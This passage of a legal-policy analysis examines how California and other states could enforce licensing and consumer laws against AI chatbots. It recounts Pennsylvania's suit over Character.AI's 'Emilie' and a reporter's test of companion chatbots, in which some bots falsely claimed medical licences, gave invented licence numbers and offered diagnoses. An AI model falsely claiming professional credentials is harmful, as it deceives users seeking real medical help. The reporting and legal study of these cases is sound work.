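Section 90012 of the Financial Code gives the DFPI more remedies than any board has. The department can seek to cancel or rewrite contracts, return customers' money, take away profits and restrict what a company does. It can also make the company pay to notify the public of its violation. The penalties have three tiers based on the company's state of mind. The table gives the limits as of January 2025 and applies them to a personal finance assistant that has 10,000 unlawful conversations in 30 days, counting each conversation as one act.

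| Type of violation | Limit in the statute | Limit for 10,000 conversations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The greater of $5,000 a day or $2,500 per act | $25 million |
| Reckless | The greater of $25,000 a day or $10,000 per act | $100 million |
| Knowing | The lowest of 1% of total assets, $1 million a day or $25,000 per act | $30 million, or less if the company has assets below $3 billion |

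The last row follows from the statute's text, though it looks wrong. The statute uses the greater amount for ordinary and reckless violations and the lesser amount for knowing ones. A start-up with $100 million in assets would face at most $1 million for cheating customers deliberately, but up to $25 million for doing it by accident. The DFPI could probably avoid this by alleging only recklessness, though the company might then argue that it broke the law knowingly to get the lower maximum.

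Proving recklessness would depend on what the developer knew. Employees don't read most conversations, so the first few hundred bad answers may be an ordinary violation. Recklessness would be easier to prove if the company had received complaints or a letter from the department and hadn't changed the product. This is one reason for a regulator to send a warning before suing, even if it expects the company to ignore it.

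The department must consider the company's financial resources, its good faith, the gravity of the violation, the risk or loss to consumers and any earlier violations. It may also reduce or cancel a penalty. A company that cooperates would therefore expect to pay far less than the limits in the table.

### How a UCL suit works

The UCL lets a prosecutor treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. If a chatbot company breaks section 2052 by practising medicine, or AB 489 by using a doctor's title, the prosecutor can sue under the UCL for an injunction and penalties without first convicting anyone of a crime. The prosecutor can also argue that a practice was unfair or fraudulent even if no other statute forbids it. Bonta's suit against OpenAI combines a claim of this kind with one for public nuisance.

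Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, the public officials who can sue are the attorney general, district attorneys, the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, and some other city and county lawyers. The boards, the DFPI and the BCSA are not on the list. The prosecutor may act on a complaint from a board or a state officer, according to the wording in a bill from the California Legislature (2021). Chopra's departments can therefore investigate a company and hand over the file, but the prosecutor decides what to do with it.

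Private individuals can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property, which excludes most people who used a free chatbot, however bad its advice was. *California § 17206* reserves civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for suits by public prosecutors, so private plaintiffs cannot collect them.

False advertising carries a separate penalty of up to the same amount under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. Prosecutors often seek both penalties. In the California Attorney General's *People v. Hyundai*, for example, the complaint relied on both statutes and described the penalties under each as mandatory.

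### Counting 10,000 conversations

Suppose a prosecutor proves that a company's chatbot had 10,000 unlawful conversations with Californians. At $2,500 per conversation, the UCL penalty could reach $25 million. If every conversation also counted as a false advertisement, the limit would double to $50 million.

The UCL does not define a violation, however, so the judge has to decide what to count. If the 10,000 conversations involved only 2,000 people and the judge counted people, the limit would fall to $5 million. The company might argue that it made only one decision, to release the product, so the limit is $2,500. The prosecutor could reply that the chatbot called itself a doctor six times in each conversation and that AB 489 makes each use a separate violation. That would be 60,000 violations and a limit of $150 million.

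Counting one violation per person seems most sensible when the wrong is deception, because someone who already believes she is talking to a doctor is not deceived again each time she reads the word. Counting one per conversation makes more sense for unlicensed diagnosis, since each new diagnosis could do new harm. Counting only one violation in total, as the company suggests, would make the penalty meaningless for any product with many users, and a judge would be unlikely to accept it.

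The judge must choose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The false advertising statute requires the court to consider the relevant circumstances that the parties present. For a chatbot company, these might include how many people followed the bad advice, how quickly the company fixed the problem and how much money it has. If each conversation counted as a violation, a $50 penalty for each of 10,000 conversations would total $500,000.

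A large developer could pay any of these sums, except perhaps the highest, without much trouble. But after a judgment, every other prosecutor in the state would know that the theory works, and each new model could produce another 10,000 conversations.

### The Aspen Dental settlement

No California court appears to have decided a case of unlicensed practice against an AI developer. The closest recent example is a settlement with Aspen Dental Management that Bonta announced on 7 May 2026, subject to court approval. The company provides business services to more than a thousand dental offices nationwide, including 19 in California, which it entered in 2019.

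Licensed dentists worked in Aspen's offices, but Bonta alleged that the company had taken over decisions that the law reserves for dentists, violating California's ban on the corporate practice of dentistry. According to the California Attorney General, Aspen chose, bought, equipped and staffed the offices, and controlled details down to the artwork in the bathrooms. It offered hygienists $50 or $100 for each set of clear aligners they sold. Some of its advertisements claimed that the offices worked with all insurance, although they did not accept state or federal insurance programmes. Bonta treated these practices as violations of the UCL as well.

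Aspen agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution for certain patients. It may no longer practise dentistry, which includes owning or managing a dental office. It also may not choose a replacement when a dentist-owner leaves, base its fees on an office's revenue or profits, or pay the office's staff bonuses for selling treatments. Its advertisements must clearly name the dentist who owns the practice, and it must register with the Dental Board as an advertising and referral service.

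Aspen's penalty comes to about $105,000 for each California office. The company had treated tens of thousands of patients in the state, and if a court had counted one violation for each of 20,000 patients, the maximum penalty under the UCL would have been $50 million. Aspen agreed to pay 4% of that. The changes to its business probably matter more, since it can no longer take a share of what its dentists earn.

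The case is useful to Chopra because it shows that California will use the UCL to enforce professional licensing rules against a large company that holds no licence, and can get a detailed settlement. It is less useful for judging whether software can practise medicine. Aspen's managers were people who made decisions about dental offices, so the state did not have to show that a machine's output was the company's own act. No judge ruled on the allegations, and the case was brought by the attorney general, not the Dental Board, which is part of the DCA.

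An AI company could settle on similar terms. It might agree to keep protected titles out of its characters' names, show a clear notice, put a licensed doctor in charge of anything it markets as medical advice and let an outsider check samples of its conversations. Settling would be quicker than a trial, and neither side would risk losing on the question of who is practising medicine.

### How many cases the agency could carry

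The DFPI has the most experienced enforcement staff in its agency, but few of them work only on the CCFPL. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposal requested $15.34 million a year to keep 53 CCFPL posts. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review lists three of these posts in enforcement and five in the legal division, compared with ten in public affairs. The DFPI's earlier request, *Continuation of California Consumer Financial Protection* (2024), listed the three enforcement posts as two lawyers and an investigator.

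The rest of the department can help them. Its whole enforcement division expected to have 71 people in 2023–24, up from about 46 five years earlier. But those 71 people also enforce the department's other laws, and the 699 CCFPL investigations of 2024 alone come to about ten per person. A serious investigation of an AI developer would mean not investigating some debt collectors and crypto kiosks.

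The health boards differ greatly in size. California's proposed state budget for 2026–27 included $84.4 million and about 195 posts for the Medical Board, $7.9 million and 26 posts for the Board of Psychology, and $14.7 million and 67 posts for the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses counsellors and family therapists. These boards run mainly on licence fees, so California's psychologists would largely pay for a case against a chatbot that claimed to be a psychologist.

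The cost of a case is uncertain, but the budget papers allow a rough estimate. The DFPI's enforcement posts for debt collection cost about $306,000 each a year, so a team of five lawyers and investigators would cost about $1.5 million a year, excluding expert witnesses. That sum is less than 2% of the Medical Board's budget but almost a fifth of the Board of Psychology's. Boards must also pay the attorney general for legal work. The State Athletic Commission, which regulates boxing on about $2 million a year, has needed an extra $766,000 since 2021–22 because of litigation against it.

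On these figures, the agency could probably manage one or two fully contested cases against leading developers at a time, most likely one brought by the DFPI and one by the Medical Board using the attorney general's lawyers. It could handle many more cases against small companies, which would often settle or change their products after receiving a letter. The departments may therefore choose easier cases, despite Chopra's promise in July to go after the largest risks.

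## What other states have done: Pennsylvania's lawsuit and Utah's waivers

Pennsylvania has already filed the kind of lawsuit that Chopra says his agency is considering. On 1 May 2026 its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. Utah, by contrast, has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against companies that test medical AI under supervision. A few other states have passed laws specifically about AI therapy.

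### The investigation of "Emilie"

In February, Pennsylvania's Department of State, which includes the medical board, set up a task force to look for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, reported that the task force had 12 employees and that the department's complaint system for "Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot" had received 18 complaints by May. California has about three times as many people, so a similar system there might receive about 18 complaints a month. The Medical Board of California already receives around 800 complaints of all kinds each month.

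The department told White that the source of the complaint about Character.AI was confidential. Governor Josh Shapiro said on CNN that he had challenged the department to use the technology and see what risks it posed, so the state may not have waited for a patient to come forward.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his government email address and searched the site for "psychiatry". From the large number of characters that came up, he chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

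He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help, and it replied: "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it had a licence there too and had done "a stint in Philadelphia", and it gave the licence number as PS306189. No doctor in the state has a valid licence with that number.

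Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April. The department does not define an interaction, and if each message counts as one, a few hundred regular users could account for the total. The figure covers users everywhere, and there is no public count of how many asked about a licence. Emilie was one of more than 18 million characters on the platform, which had more than 20 million monthly users.

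### A single legal claim

The board sued under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which was written for people and does not mention AI. The act bars anyone without a licence from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or claiming the authority to practise it, whether through a title such as "physician" or in any other way. The petition's only count relies mainly on the title "psychiatrist" and the false licence number. The board therefore does not have to prove that Emilie diagnosed the investigator or gave bad advice.

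Under the Act, the board also does not have to show that the conduct injured anyone, and a court that finds unlawful practice "shall" order the violator to stop until it gets a licence.

The petition is weakest in connecting Emilie to the company. The board alleges that Character Technologies practises medicine by "allowing" a character that claims to be a doctor to talk to the public. It does not allege that anyone at the company knew about Emilie, or explain why allowing such a claim is the same as making it. The company can point out that a user created the character, but its own model generated the replies, including, as far as the petition shows, the licence number. That makes the number better evidence against the company than the job title in Emilie's description.

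Pennsylvania asked the court to order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", and did not request a fine or refunds. The state announced that it wanted an order to stop the conduct immediately, and Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* says the state is seeking a preliminary injunction, but the petition's closing request does not mention one.

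It is also unclear what the company would have to change. It could try to stop its model from claiming licences, or it could remove every character that calls itself a doctor. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) describes the suit as aimed at characters that "purport to be health care professionals", which would suggest the broader change. Stopping the licence claims would be much easier, because the company could test for them without deciding which of 18 million characters were medical.

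### The company's answer

Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson told Engadget (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*) that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. The spokesperson also pointed to disclaimers in every chat and further warnings against relying on characters for professional advice.

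According to Mondaq, the company argues that users who know an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This defence would be useful against a patient who sued for damages, but less so against the board, whose claim does not depend on reliance. The investigator presumably knew he was talking to software, and the case does not require him to have believed otherwise.

The company could still argue that the disclaimers show Emilie was fictional and wasn't claiming medical authority, just as an actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't claiming authority to operate. The comparison is weaker when a user describes his own symptoms and asks whether the character is licensed in his state, because a television doctor never offers to assess the viewer.

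### No ruling, and a new owner

Neither a ruling in the case nor a formal answer from the company appears to be public. By October the company was bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law has an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. A request for an injunction against unlicensed practice probably fits that exception, so Pennsylvania could have continued its lawsuit.

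CNA reported that the company wanted to use the bankruptcy to resolve the states' investigations and lawsuits together. The settlement that state attorneys general were negotiating might not cover Pennsylvania's suit, because the Department of State's own lawyers filed it for the medical board.

The sale of the platform creates a more practical problem. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, plans to keep Character.AI running, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. If the judge approves the sale, an injunction against Character Technologies could bind a company that no longer runs any chatbots. The board would probably have to add the new owner to the case or start again. Buyers in bankruptcy can often avoid responsibility for the seller's past conduct, but the new owner would be responsible if a character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence after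 the sale.

State officials have a similar worry about child safety. Character.AI has voluntarily restricted what minors can do on its platform, but a buyer could reverse those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The evidence that Pennsylvania's licensing case helped to bankrupt Character.ai is weak. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Pennsylvania had asked for no money, and the company also faced lawsuits from families over the deaths of children and from Kentucky, which had sued in January under its consumer protection and privacy laws. The company also blamed the price of computing power and skilled staff.

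### Ten chatbots and five false licence numbers

A month after Pennsylvania sued, a reporter at Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, tried something similar on other sites. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026), he found ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots through online articles and message boards. On each site he chose an existing doctor character or, if necessary, wrote a description to generate one. He then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

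Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false number when asked for one. Some asked for more information before attempting a diagnosis. "Dr. Jenna", an existing Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested that the symptoms could come from depression. It claimed to have practised for five years and gave its licence number as "12345".

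On Replika, when White asked the character he had created whether it was a doctor, it replied that it couldn't give advice and suggested he contact a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after he told it that it was a doctor. A regulator would have a much better case over Dr. Jenna, which was already posing as a doctor when the user arrived, than over a character that took on the role because the user insisted.

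The test is good evidence that Character.AI was not unusual and that an ordinary user could get the same result without technical skill. But it cannot show how often this happens, because ten chatbots chosen from articles and message boards are not a representative sample, and a reporter who asks for a licence number is deliberately probing for problems, unlike most users. The test also cannot show how many people believe the answers. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor and researcher at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced users take in the disclaimers, but the test did not measure whether they do.

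Kindroid explained that if a user asks a doctor character for a licence number, the model makes up a plausible one, as it would any other detail of the role. The model cannot look up the state's register. This explanation is surely correct, and it makes deliberate fraud look unlikely. But it also means the company knows its product will invent medical licence numbers on request, which would make it harder to call the next invented number an unforeseeable glitch.

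An invented licence number can also match a real one. A Pennsylvania television station, WNEP, reported that a chatbot had given it a real doctor's licence number, according to a press round-up from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. A user who checked that number would find a genuine licence, though presumably under another name.

The general-purpose models ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed medical professionals under the same circumstances, which may be the most important result for Chopra's purposes. It suggests that their developers can largely avoid a case like Pennsylvania's, and probably already do. The models' medical answers may still be wrong. A study that Kraschnewski co-wrote in May found that doctors judged the diagnoses of common language models accurate about 76% of the time. She said the models' error rate was more than double that of an average doctor.

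### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah lets some companies openly use AI for the kind of medical work that Pennsylvania is trying to stop Character.AI from pretending to do. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that relax specified rules while a company tests a product. In its medical pilots, Utah suspends enforcement of particular licensing provisions and requires supervision in return. The agreement does not make the company a doctor or protect competitors that haven't signed one.

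Doctronic's pilot lets an AI system renew patients' existing prescriptions. Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric medication, where mistakes may be harder to notice because the patient's own account is often the main evidence. Utah signed three more agreements in October 2026.

Under the arrangement with Nolla Health, supervision can decrease in phases. At first, a physician reviews every prescription. The company can advance to a later phase only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time, and eventually physicians need to review only a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions.

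Suppose the system handles 1,000 prescriptions in the first phase. It could advance even if physicians disagreed with 50 of them, but they would see all 50. If physicians later reviewed only 100 of every 1,000 prescriptions and the disagreement rate stayed the same, they would see about five of the 50 they would disagree with. Some disagreements would be harmless, since doctors also disagree with each other about doses, but these count the same toward the 5% as a dangerous drug combination.

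Utah's agreements give Chopra's legal theory some support, because a state has little reason to suspend a licensing law that does not apply to software. But a company may want a waiver simply to remove doubt, and a state can grant one without deciding whether the company needed it.

A California clinic probably could not copy the later phases of Nolla's pilot after 1 January 2027. AB 1979 will bar clinics from using AI to perform a licensed function independently, and in those phases up to 90% of the prescriptions would get no physician review. Chopra has not announced a waiver programme. Without one, a company with a safe product has no obvious way to prove its safety to his agency before risking a lawsuit. Utah will at least collect records of how often doctors and the software disagree.

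### States that restrict AI therapy

Mondaq lists Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee among the states that have restricted AI in mental health care. These laws forbid different things, though people often describe them as bans on AI therapy. The table also includes a New York bill that passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026 and went to the Assembly.

| State | Main restriction | What it would mean for a character like Emilie |
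|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for support, but it may not make therapeutic decisions independently | Offering therapy would be unlawful even if the character admitted to being software |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, or claim that it can | The claim to be a psychiatrist would be the easiest violation to prove |
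| Tennessee | Companies may not claim that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | The title would be the problem, more than the conversation about depression |
| New York (bill) | Chatbot operators would be liable for certain professional advice that only a licence holder may give | The company could not escape liability just by telling users that the chatbot was not human |

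The New York bill would allow civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which only the attorney general could seek. An earlier version would have let private individuals sue as well.

Illinois's approach is closest to what California would have done under SB 903, which Newsom vetoed. Regulators there can object to the therapy itself, so they don't have to argue about whether a chatbot has claimed to be a professional. The drawback, as with SB 903, is that an honest and helpful chatbot may also be unlawful. Tennessee's approach is more permissive toward such products and is closer to California's AB 489.

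### Would the same case work in California?

Pennsylvania's case was easy to plead because the investigator could collect nearly all the evidence himself. The chatbot, Emilie, had a medical title in its description, claimed a licence in his state, and gave a number he could check against official records. The department described the investigation in only 13 short paragraphs, and it did not need a subpoena, an injured patient, or an explanation of how the model worked.

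If Emilie had claimed a California licence, the Medical Board of California would have had at least as good a case. AB 489 applies the ban on falsely using medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems, and Character Technologies did both. California's board could rely on that explicit rule, while Pennsylvania's has to argue that a company practises medicine by allowing a character to claim a licence. California's board would not need the false licence number to make its case, but the number would make it harder to dismiss the claim to be a doctor as a harmless nickname.

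A claim of unlicensed practice under section 2052 would be possible but less certain. The chatbot mentioned depression and said it could assess whether medication would help, but the petition does not describe a completed diagnosis or a prescription. California's lawyers would do better to lead with the chatbot's use of a professional title.

The procedure would be harder in California, because the Medical Board would need the DCA director's approval and, usually, Bonta's lawyers. But California could seek more than Pennsylvania has. It could seek refunds, perhaps for people who paid $9.99 a month for Character.AI's premium plan, and it could seek penalties through a separate UCL suit.

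California was well placed to sue Character Technologies itself. The company has its main office in Redwood City, and AB 489 had been in force for four months when Pennsylvania sued. Yet no California board appears to have brought its own case against the company. The boards may have preferred to leave it to the attorneys general who were already investigating, but their inaction is a reason to doubt that California was held back by the lack of a suitable law.

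Jordan Cohen, a healthcare lawyer not involved in the case, said in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* that if Pennsylvania wins, he sees no reason why other regulators would not bring similar claims. A Pennsylvania judgment would not bind a California court, but it would give Chopra's departments an example to follow, at least against companies whose characters pose as doctors. To win against a leading developer whose chatbot discusses depression without claiming a licence, the departments would still need to prove that the company had practised medicine. Pennsylvania's board has not tried to prove this in a case without a false claim to a licence.

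## The defences an AI company could raise

If a licensing board sued a leading developer over its chatbot's medical advice, the company could raise at least five defences. It could argue that the advice is protected speech, that federal internet law shields the company, that the licensing statute does not apply to software or its maker, that it told users the truth in its disclaimers, or that nobody could have known the old law covered the new product. Most of these defences work much better against a claim of unlicensed practice than against a claim that the chatbot falsely stated it had a licence.

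### Medical advice as speech

A state can regulate professional conduct, such as surgery, fairly freely. If it restricts speech because of its content, the First Amendment usually requires the law to survive strict scrutiny, meaning the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass that test. A chatbot gives patients only words, so its developer would want a court to treat medical advice as speech.

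Some federal appeals courts used to give weaker protection to "professional speech", meaning what licence holders tell their clients. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which encourage women not to have abortions, to give clients certain information. The Court held that professionals have much the same right to speak as everyone else, with two exceptions. A state may require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their services, and it may regulate conduct in a way that incidentally restricts speech. States then argued that talking to a patient is part of treatment and therefore conduct.

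That argument became much harder to make on 31 March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. Colorado barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring either. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law as applied to Chiles restricted speech based on viewpoint. It found that the lower courts had used too lenient a test and sent the case back to them. The ruling did not affect the ban on physical techniques such as electric shocks, which Chiles had not challenged.

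Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion defined "incidental" narrowly. For a law to qualify, the speech must be closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or the law must have nothing to do with the message, like a ban on outdoor fires that happens to stop someone burning a flag. It is not enough that the law mostly covers conduct. Section 2052 mostly covers conduct, but if the Medical Board applied it to a chatbot that told a user she had pneumonia, the Board would be punishing only speech. Gorsuch also noted that malpractice law leaves room for speech because a patient must prove an injury. A company would surely point out that Section 2052 requires no injury.

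Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that the decision could significantly weaken states' arguments in other disputes over medical practice. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared a similar effect and argued that states have long controlled medical treatment and should not lose that power when a professional delivers the treatment in words.

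But the majority also wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications a person needs, unlike a law that dictates what a qualified person thinks. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law restricting content without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question." Section 2052 looks like that kind of law, because it forbids an unlicensed person to tell a patient that she has depression or to examine her and tell her that she does not.

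### Two rulings in August

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, faced Kagan's harder question five months later. Two specialists from other states wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without getting a New Jersey licence. One had treated a boy for a rare cancer when he was 18 months old. He is now a teenager in New Jersey who needs yearly scans, and his family wanted to consult her if one showed anything unusual.

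The court ruled against the doctors on 31 August in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (Hardiman, 2026), but it accepted several of their arguments. It treated diagnosis and advice as speech, found that the licence rule restricts that speech by its content, and rejected New Jersey's argument that the restriction is only incidental to regulating conduct.

The doctors lost because medical licensing has long covered speech. England began licensing physicians in 1518, when they mostly observed and prescribed and left manual work to others. By 1898 every American state required a medical licence, and courts have applied these laws to people who only talked. In 1907 a New York court upheld the conviction of someone who diagnosed a disease and recommended a diet but gave no drugs. New Jersey's courts later found that a food-store owner had practised medicine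 by telling people what was wrong with them and why.

States rarely enforced their early licensing laws, however, and repealed most of them before the Civil War. Hardiman acknowledged this and relied mainly on the tradition since the late 19th century. He concluded that strict scrutiny was inappropriate and that the New Jersey rule would survive intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

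*MacDonald* is probably the best precedent California has for a case about chatbot advice. It upholds a licence requirement for advice alone, and it draws nearly the same line as the California attorney general's old opinions. People without a licence may take part in public debate about medicine but may not diagnose individual patients.

The ruling's weakness for California is that the court thought the burden on the doctors was slight. By their own account, they could get a New Jersey licence for $550 in about three months, or for $700 within weeks through an agreement between states. An AI developer cannot get a medical licence. It could have licensed doctors oversee the answers, but with millions of conversations a day, requiring that would amount to a ban. The company would argue that California could require warnings, safety tests or referrals to a doctor instead. The state would reply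 that licensing laws have always kept unqualified people from giving professional advice, and that software is unqualified too. That is a good answer, although a person, unlike software, can qualify by going to medical school.

The ruling has other limits. Both sides agreed that the specialists' consultations were medical practice, so the court expressly left open what other speech a licensing law can cover. The ruling also does not bind California's courts.

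In the other August case, *Kory v. Bonta*, a California court ruled against the state on 5 August. Judge William Shubb barred Bonta and the heads of two medical boards from investigating or disciplining three doctors over the views they express when advising patients about COVID-19. According to The Defender's *Federal Judge Blocks California From Disciplining Doctors for COVID Medical Advice*, published by the group that is paying for the lawsuit, the boards may still act if one of the doctors does not tell a patient about material risks or reasonable alternatives. They may not treat a refusal to repeat the government's position as a breach of the standard of care.

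Shubb had refused the same request in April 2024. The doctors' lawyer, Jaffe (2024), wrote in *Judge Shubb Denies the Preliminary Injunction in Kory v. Bonta* that the judge then regarded anything a doctor tells a patient about medical care as incidental to treatment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed with Shubb, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Jaffe, 2026, *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta*). By then the Supreme Court had decided *Chiles*. The doctors asked Shubb again and won. His reversal is good evidence of how much *Chiles* changed the position of California's boards.

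The doctors' supporters have overstated the order. Grimes (2026) quotes Kory saying that the government will never again get to tell doctors what they can say. The order protects only three people, and only until the case ends. The Independent Medical Alliance, which Kory used to lead, quotes the judge's finding that they are "likely to succeed", which is a prediction and not a final ruling.

The two August decisions are compatible. New Jersey required the specialists to have a licence, whatever they told their patients. In Shubb's view, California probably treated its doctors differently depending on which side they took. If the Medical Board sued every company whose chatbot diagnosed individual users, it would be in New Jersey's position. If it sued only companies whose chatbots recommended ivermectin for COVID, it would risk losing as it did in *Kory*. This is awkward for a regulator,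 which would naturally start with the worst advice.

The state has less historical support for its case on AI therapy than on medicine. Gorsuch observed in *Chiles* that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), another federal appeals court upheld New York's licence for mental health counsellors on different grounds. It reasoned that the law depended on a conversation's therapeutic purpose, not its content, since client and counsellor might discuss anything from work to favourite films. California's counselling board could use that argument, but the Third Circuit declined to extend it to medical diagnosis.

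Financial licensing requirements are easier for California to defend. Lending money and holding deposits are conduct, so the First Amendment barely applies. Investment advice is speech, but a company can register as an adviser, and that burden looks more like the one in *MacDonald*. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on advisers did not cover newsletters that gave everyone the same advice. An AI assistant that has read a customer's bank statements is much less like a newsletter, because it can tailor its advice to that customer.

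### Whether a chatbot speaks

All these arguments assume that a chatbot's output is speech under the Constitution. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida was not prepared to hold that it was. Character Technologies, sued by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, had asked for the case to be dismissed on free speech grounds. Conway refused at that early stage, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

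In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a California case involving AI, Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny to a state law against "materially deceptive" election content. The case seems more favourable to AI companies, but it concerns a different issue because the law dealt with material that people chose to post, so there was no doubt that a human being was speaking.

The company's better argument is probably its users' right to receive information. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and a user who asks about her symptoms wants to hear the answer. But two patients were among the plaintiffs in *MacDonald*, and they lost along with the doctors.

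### False claims to a licence

A state can defend a ban on false licence claims much more easily than a ban on giving advice. *Chiles* lists fraud among the few kinds of speech that governments have always been able to restrict for their content, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising either. "I am licensed in California" is a factual claim that anyone can check. Banning a chatbot from making that claim when it is false suppresses no opinion about medicine, and the company can still offer the same answers without claiming a licence.

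The Constitution protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Fraud is different because it involves more than a false statement, such as an attempt to get something from the person who believes it. A company could use *Alvarez* to defend a chatbot that played a surgeon in a story at the user's request. AB 489 has no exception for fiction, so a judge might have to create one. Such a ruling would leave the rest of the law intact, just as *Chiles* left Colorado free to ban electric shocks.

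The argument is much weaker for a company that promotes a "doctor" to people searching for medical help. Those users are asking for advice about their real lives, and the company gains their time, data or subscription.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to protect websites from liability for what their users post. A website may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider, and a state cannot enforce a law that conflicts with this rule. Content providers include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so an AI company's defence depends on whether it helped create or develop the words at issue.

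ChatGPT's users write the questions, but OpenAI's model writes the answers. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines other people's text, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. But a search engine displays sentences that somebody else wrote, while a language model can compose new ones. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poems and polemics would fall outside Section 230's protection. His remark isn't a ruling, but it closely follows the statute's wording.

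Section 230 is harder to apply to characters designed by users. The Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar mixture of company and user input in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for a flatmate to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and the court held that the website had helped to develop any unlawful content in the answers. The website kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

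A character's description is like the blank box. If a user typed "Doctor of psychiatry", Section 230 may well protect the company from a claim based on that phrase alone. The character's replies are different because the company's model writes them. A board suing over a character like Emilie should therefore build its case on the invented licence number and use the description as background. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Florida court to dismiss the lawsuit there, perhaps because its lawyers had little confidence in that defence.

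### Who is practising

The "person" in section 2052 can be a company, but a developer would argue that none of its employees formed a judgment about the patient and that its model only predicted the next words. The developer would add that courts often resolve genuine doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that the legislature mentioned AI in AB 489 and AB 1979 but did not change section 2052.

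The state would answer that companies always act through something else, usually their employees and often their machines. A tribunal in British Columbia took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. This was a small foreign case about careless statements, but a California judge would probably find the reasoning persuasive.

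Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to lawsuits over harm to the plaintiff, so it fits a suit by an injured patient better than a board's request for an injunction when nobody has been hurt.

Pennsylvania's lawsuit avoids the problem by relying on the chatbot Emilie's claim to be a licensed doctor (*When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor*, National Law Review, 2026). That approach works only if the chatbot makes such a claim.

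The company would also have trouble combining this defence with a First Amendment one. It would have to argue that the chatbot's words express something it chose to say, to claim its own right to free speech, and also that those words are not its own act, to deny practising medicine. Lawyers may argue inconsistent defences in the same case, but a judge would notice the conflict. The state has a milder version of the problem if it argues both that the company diagnosed a patient and that nobody was speaking.

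On balance, the state's reading seems better for a product that a company designs and sells to interpret symptoms. For a general-purpose chatbot, either reading could be the better one.

### Disclaimers and fiction

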